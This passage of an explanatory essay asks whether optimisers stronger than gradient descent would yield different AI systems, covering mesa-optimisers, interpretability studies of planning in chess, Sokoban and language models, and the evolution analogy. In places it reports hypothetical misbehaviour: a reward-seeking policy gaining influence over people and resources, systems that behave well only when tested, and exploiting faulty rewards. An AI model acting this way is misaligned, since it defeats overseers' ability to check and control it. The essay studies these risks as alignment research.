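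In a 2021 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do better alignment research than people would be dangerous because its work was so powerful, even if gradient descent had produced it. On that view, a powerful system is no safer because a weak search method found it.

### A box that returns the best answer

Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, imagined a magic box called Opt. Someone gives it a program $U$ that scores every string of $n$ bits, and the box returns the string with the highest score,

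$$\mathrm{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} U(x),$$

for only $n$ times the cost of scoring one string. With 100 bits, trying every string would take about $10^{30}$ evaluations, but the box would need only as much computation as 100. A real program that could do this would solve every problem in NP quickly, so most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The bits could encode a network's weights or the text of a program, so the box could replace gradient descent. Christiano describes a simple AI that collects data from many sensors, one of which reports a reward. It uses the box to find a program that predicts the data, then to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward when it interacts with that program. Over a long enough period, the best-scoring policy might be to gain influence over people and resources to secure the reward. The danger would come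 from the reward and from how thoroughly the box had searched for ways to get it, since the box itself would have no aims.

Christiano asked whether someone could use the box to build an AI that was just as capable but safe. He thought local search would probably be easier to make safe. It produces a long series of slightly different networks, so people can use each one to help them judge the next, whereas the box gives only a finished answer.

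The box would also make it easier to check the finished system. People could use it to search for an input that made the system behave badly, and refuse to run the system if the box found one. But the box could search only for behaviour that some program could recognise as bad. One commenter doubted that anyone could write such a program for a system that behaved well whenever it was being tested.

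### Why a stronger search might find another search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search either. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the loss that training reduced.

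One of their arguments is that a search can be a short way to write down a complicated set of actions. Suppose a program must find its way through a particular maze, with three choices at each junction. Listing the right choices takes about 1,585 bits for 1,000 junctions and 15,850 bits for 10,000. A program that searches any maze for a way out stays about the same length however large the maze is. If that program takes 5,000 bits, it is shorter than the list for the larger maze, and an optimiser that looked for the shortest working program would choose it even if training included only that one maze.

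Another argument concerns whether training or the finished network should do the searching. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits and there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different response. If the network can supply $x$ bits by searching when a situation arises, and training must spend $f(x)$ bits to give it that ability, then the total for each situation is

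$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Varied tasks favour networks that search. For example, suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With ten kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 102.5 bits per situation, compared with 100 without internal search. With 100 kinds, the best choice is to spend all the training on the ability to search, which gives 31.6 bits per situation, compared with 10 without it.

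Stronger training does not have the same effect in this model. If $P$ rises to 100,000 with 100 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 50. Internal search then supplies only 50 of the 1,025 bits, because a powerful enough training method can prepare good responses in advance.

The better reason to expect a stronger optimiser to produce a different kind of system is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. A local search such as gradient descent finds a network only if a path of mostly small improvements leads to it. A network that plans needs three parts: one to propose actions, one to predict their results and one to compare them. Suppose that adding any one or two of these parts raises the loss by 1%, because they take over units that were already useful, but adding all three lowers it by 20%. Gradient descent would not add the first part. A global search would compare finished networks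 and choose the one with all three.

A stronger optimiser could find some solutions that gradient descent misses. In the parity problem, for example, a global search could find suitable weights even though the slope gives gradient descent almost no help. No one knows how many useful abilities are out of gradient descent's reach for the same reason.

### Why the results might be much the same

The compression argument works only if training prefers short programs. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, argues that training has no such preference. Engineers fix the size of a network before training, so the network gains nothing by using a compact method. Its computation is limited, however, and a short program can be very slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. If a network has 50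 layers, any that it uses to compare options are unavailable for better rules of thumb.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a search need not try many options. He argued that people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into smaller ones and using analogies, and that a network could do the same with little computation. The dispute is partly about definitions. The post counts a method as search only if it evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth includes any general way of finding good plans for a wide range of goals. The post also acknowledges that training might favour search on tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes.

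Gradient descent may also be a strong optimiser already. Each step can adjust every parameter of a billion-parameter network in a coordinated way. Quintin Pope lists many attempts to improve on current training in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), including optimisers that are themselves trained networks and methods that use curvature. He writes that most work poorly and that the successful ones usually fit into existing ways of training and aligning models. SOAP and Muon fit this pattern, since they have mostly saved training time.

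Pope also thinks the data influence the result more than the optimiser's details do. He cites an experiment that trained an ImageNet classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. This suggests that training explores a tiny part of the space of possible networks. But the experimenters chose the 40 directions these numbers controlled from an ordinary training run, so the result is weak evidence of where a global search would end up.

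A higher score on the same measure need not mean that a system has learned something different. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so even perfect optimisation would not favour either goal. The two would earn different rewards if the training mazes also included blue doors.

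If two language models both reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited text, they would give the same probabilities for any passage that could occur in it, however they were trained. They could still compute those probabilities differently, and respond differently to input unlike anything in that text.

The choice of optimiser can matter more when data is limited. The L-BFGS results on handwritten digits are small-scale evidence that a stronger optimiser can find a different solution, but they don't suggest that the resulting networks were planning.

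### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Gradient descent can produce networks that look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information it stores at each square. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. Each puzzle had a single best line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves.

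Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered position in which the right move was weaker. They copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the second run into the first. If the network became much less likely to choose the right move, the numbers they had replaced held information it used to choose that move.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

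They also found a component in layer 12 that often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They trained a simple classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

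Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth), though the seventh seemed close to the limit. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

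A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the solution at an intermediate layer but chose a different move at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The same tests as before showed that the look-ahead was still working.

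In these puzzles, the network's last layers seemed to override the correct solution with a preference for safe moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually played a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective didn't cause the fault. Such positions had probably never come up in training. A stronger optimiser applied to the same games might therefore leave the fault in place, since correcting it would hardly lower the training loss.

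### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's network learned to imitate a program that searches, so it may have been unusually likely to learn look-ahead. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban had no such program to copy. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for success but gave it no planning procedure or model of how the game works.

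In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, where it would later push each box. They found that the network built several plans at a time, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes started with a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

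To test whether these plans controlled the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal state to represent the long one. Altering the last layer this way made the network walk the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

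More time to compute also helped. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the solve rate of this type of network rises by 4.7% when it processes the first position ten times before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that one such network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also showed that training encouraged the network to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

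These results fit the 2022 post's exception for tasks with few shortcuts. They also show that gradient descent can find a planner when planning helps with the task, even if nobody supplies one.

The evidence from language models is more modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing its representation of the later word made "an" less likely.

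The models often had a rhyme ready in advance but rarely planned the whole line of verse to lead to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information about future words that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses, so detecting a future word is not enough to show planning. It reports that where this information affects the output depends on the model's size and architecture.

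Theory now supports the claim that local training can produce a search procedure. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a transformer depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. The training data must include suitable worked examples. With $k$ layers, the network in the proof can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten.

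Internal look-ahead therefore does not require a stronger optimiser, though one might find deeper or more reliable forms of it. In all these experiments, the networks used look-ahead for the task they were trained on. None of the experiments tested whether a network had aims beyond that task.

### Natural selection, the other crude search

Natural selection is a cruder search than gradient descent, yet it produced the human brain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, use this example to argue that training a system for a goal does not give the system that goal. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, but people use contraception to avoid having children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to give similarly poor control over an AI's goals. If the comparison is sound, it is evidence against the idea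 that a weak search is safe, because natural selection is very weak and still produced powerful planners with their own goals.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) expects people to write the learning algorithm for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) themselves. His reasons are that such algorithms rest on a few simple principles and take so much computation to run that testing millions of candidates would be impractical. He therefore rejects the evolution analogy, which assumes that an automatic search will do most of the design and that the system it finds will then be intelligent without further help from that search. He instead compares the human genome to the code that trains a network, and the learning in a person's lifetime to the training.

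Language models support part of this, since people designed the transformer and the procedure that trains it. But Byrnes also thought AGI would probably need to keep learning while it worked on a problem, as people do. Language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics even though their weights normally stay fixed after training. They can write out notes and reasoning as they work, which may partly substitute for the continual learning he expected.

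Pope objects that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards, but it could not directly set what a person comes to want. It also could not reward people for valuing the spread of their genes, because their ancestors had no such concept. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, and a language model's training text is full of human values.

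Pope applies this to one of Yudkowsky's examples, the human taste for ice cream. Evolution gave people a reward for eating sugar, fat and salt, so eating ice cream makes them want more of it. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this may be hard, because developers often use learned rewards without knowing exactly what those rewards favour. The experiments on imperfect measures show how serious this difficulty can be.

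The two searches also receive very different amounts of information. If half of each generation fails to reproduce, selection supplies roughly one bit per generation. David MacKay calculated that sexual reproduction can raise this to about the square root of the genome's size in bits, or some 77,000 bits for a genome of six billion bits. One step of gradient descent on a billion-parameter network uses a billion slopes, though they are noisy and far from independent.

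The genome also has little room for detail. Yudkowsky estimates that about 7.5 megabytes of it describe how to wire the brain, which has around 100 trillion connections. This is about 0.6 bits per million connections, so most of the detail must come from learning. This limit may have favoured compact, general methods of solving problems, including search. Gradient descent has no such limit, because it sets each weight separately.

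Selective breeding is a closer comparison in one respect, because a breeder decides which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the training data and rewards. People have bred dogs that seldom attack them, though natural selection alone would not have favoured every trait breeders wanted. Breeding still relies on random variation and acts on behaviour through genes, so it gives less precise control than gradient descent.

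| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback at each step | Which organisms reproduce | Which animals the breeder picks | A slope for every parameter |
| What changes | Genes that shape a learning brain | Genes that shape a learning brain | The weights that produce behaviour |
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |

Choosing the conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. A breeder who rewards friendliness towards people may get an animal that is friendly only when someone is watching. Developers can't inspect every passage in trillions of words of training text, and their rewards may be wrong, but they can change both when they find a fault. Nobody checked whether the brains produced by natural selection aimed at reproductive success, so human evolution is weak evidence about training that people monitor and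 correct.

### Which kind of strength would matter?

If "stronger" means taking better steps on the same network and data, a stronger optimiser would most likely produce a similar system with less training. Faults that the loss doesn't penalise, such as Leela's excessive caution in rare positions, could remain. If the reward is faulty, the system might still behave in new ways, because even a modestly better search can find a loophole.

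A true global search over the weights is more likely to produce something different, because it could find networks that no series of small improvements leads to. Some might plan much better than today's networks, and others might exploit the training measure in ways gradient descent had missed. The guess-and-check experiments don't settle this, because they found typical networks that fitted a small training set, whereas a global search for the highest score could pick out a very unusual one.

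The compression argument would apply fully to an optimiser that searched for the shortest working program. Such an optimiser would also limit how much detail the program could hold, much as the genome's size does, because a short program would have to work out most of its behaviour as it ran. Natural selection would therefore be a better comparison for this kind of optimiser than it is for gradient descent.

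Searching further ahead at run time changes a system's behaviour without changing its weights, as tree search did for AlphaGo Zero. An AI that designed or trained other systems would raise Yudkowsky's original worry about neutrality, because it might prefer some results for reasons other than their scores.

Nobody has trained a large network by global search, so predictions about what it would find rest on theory, analogy and very small experiments.
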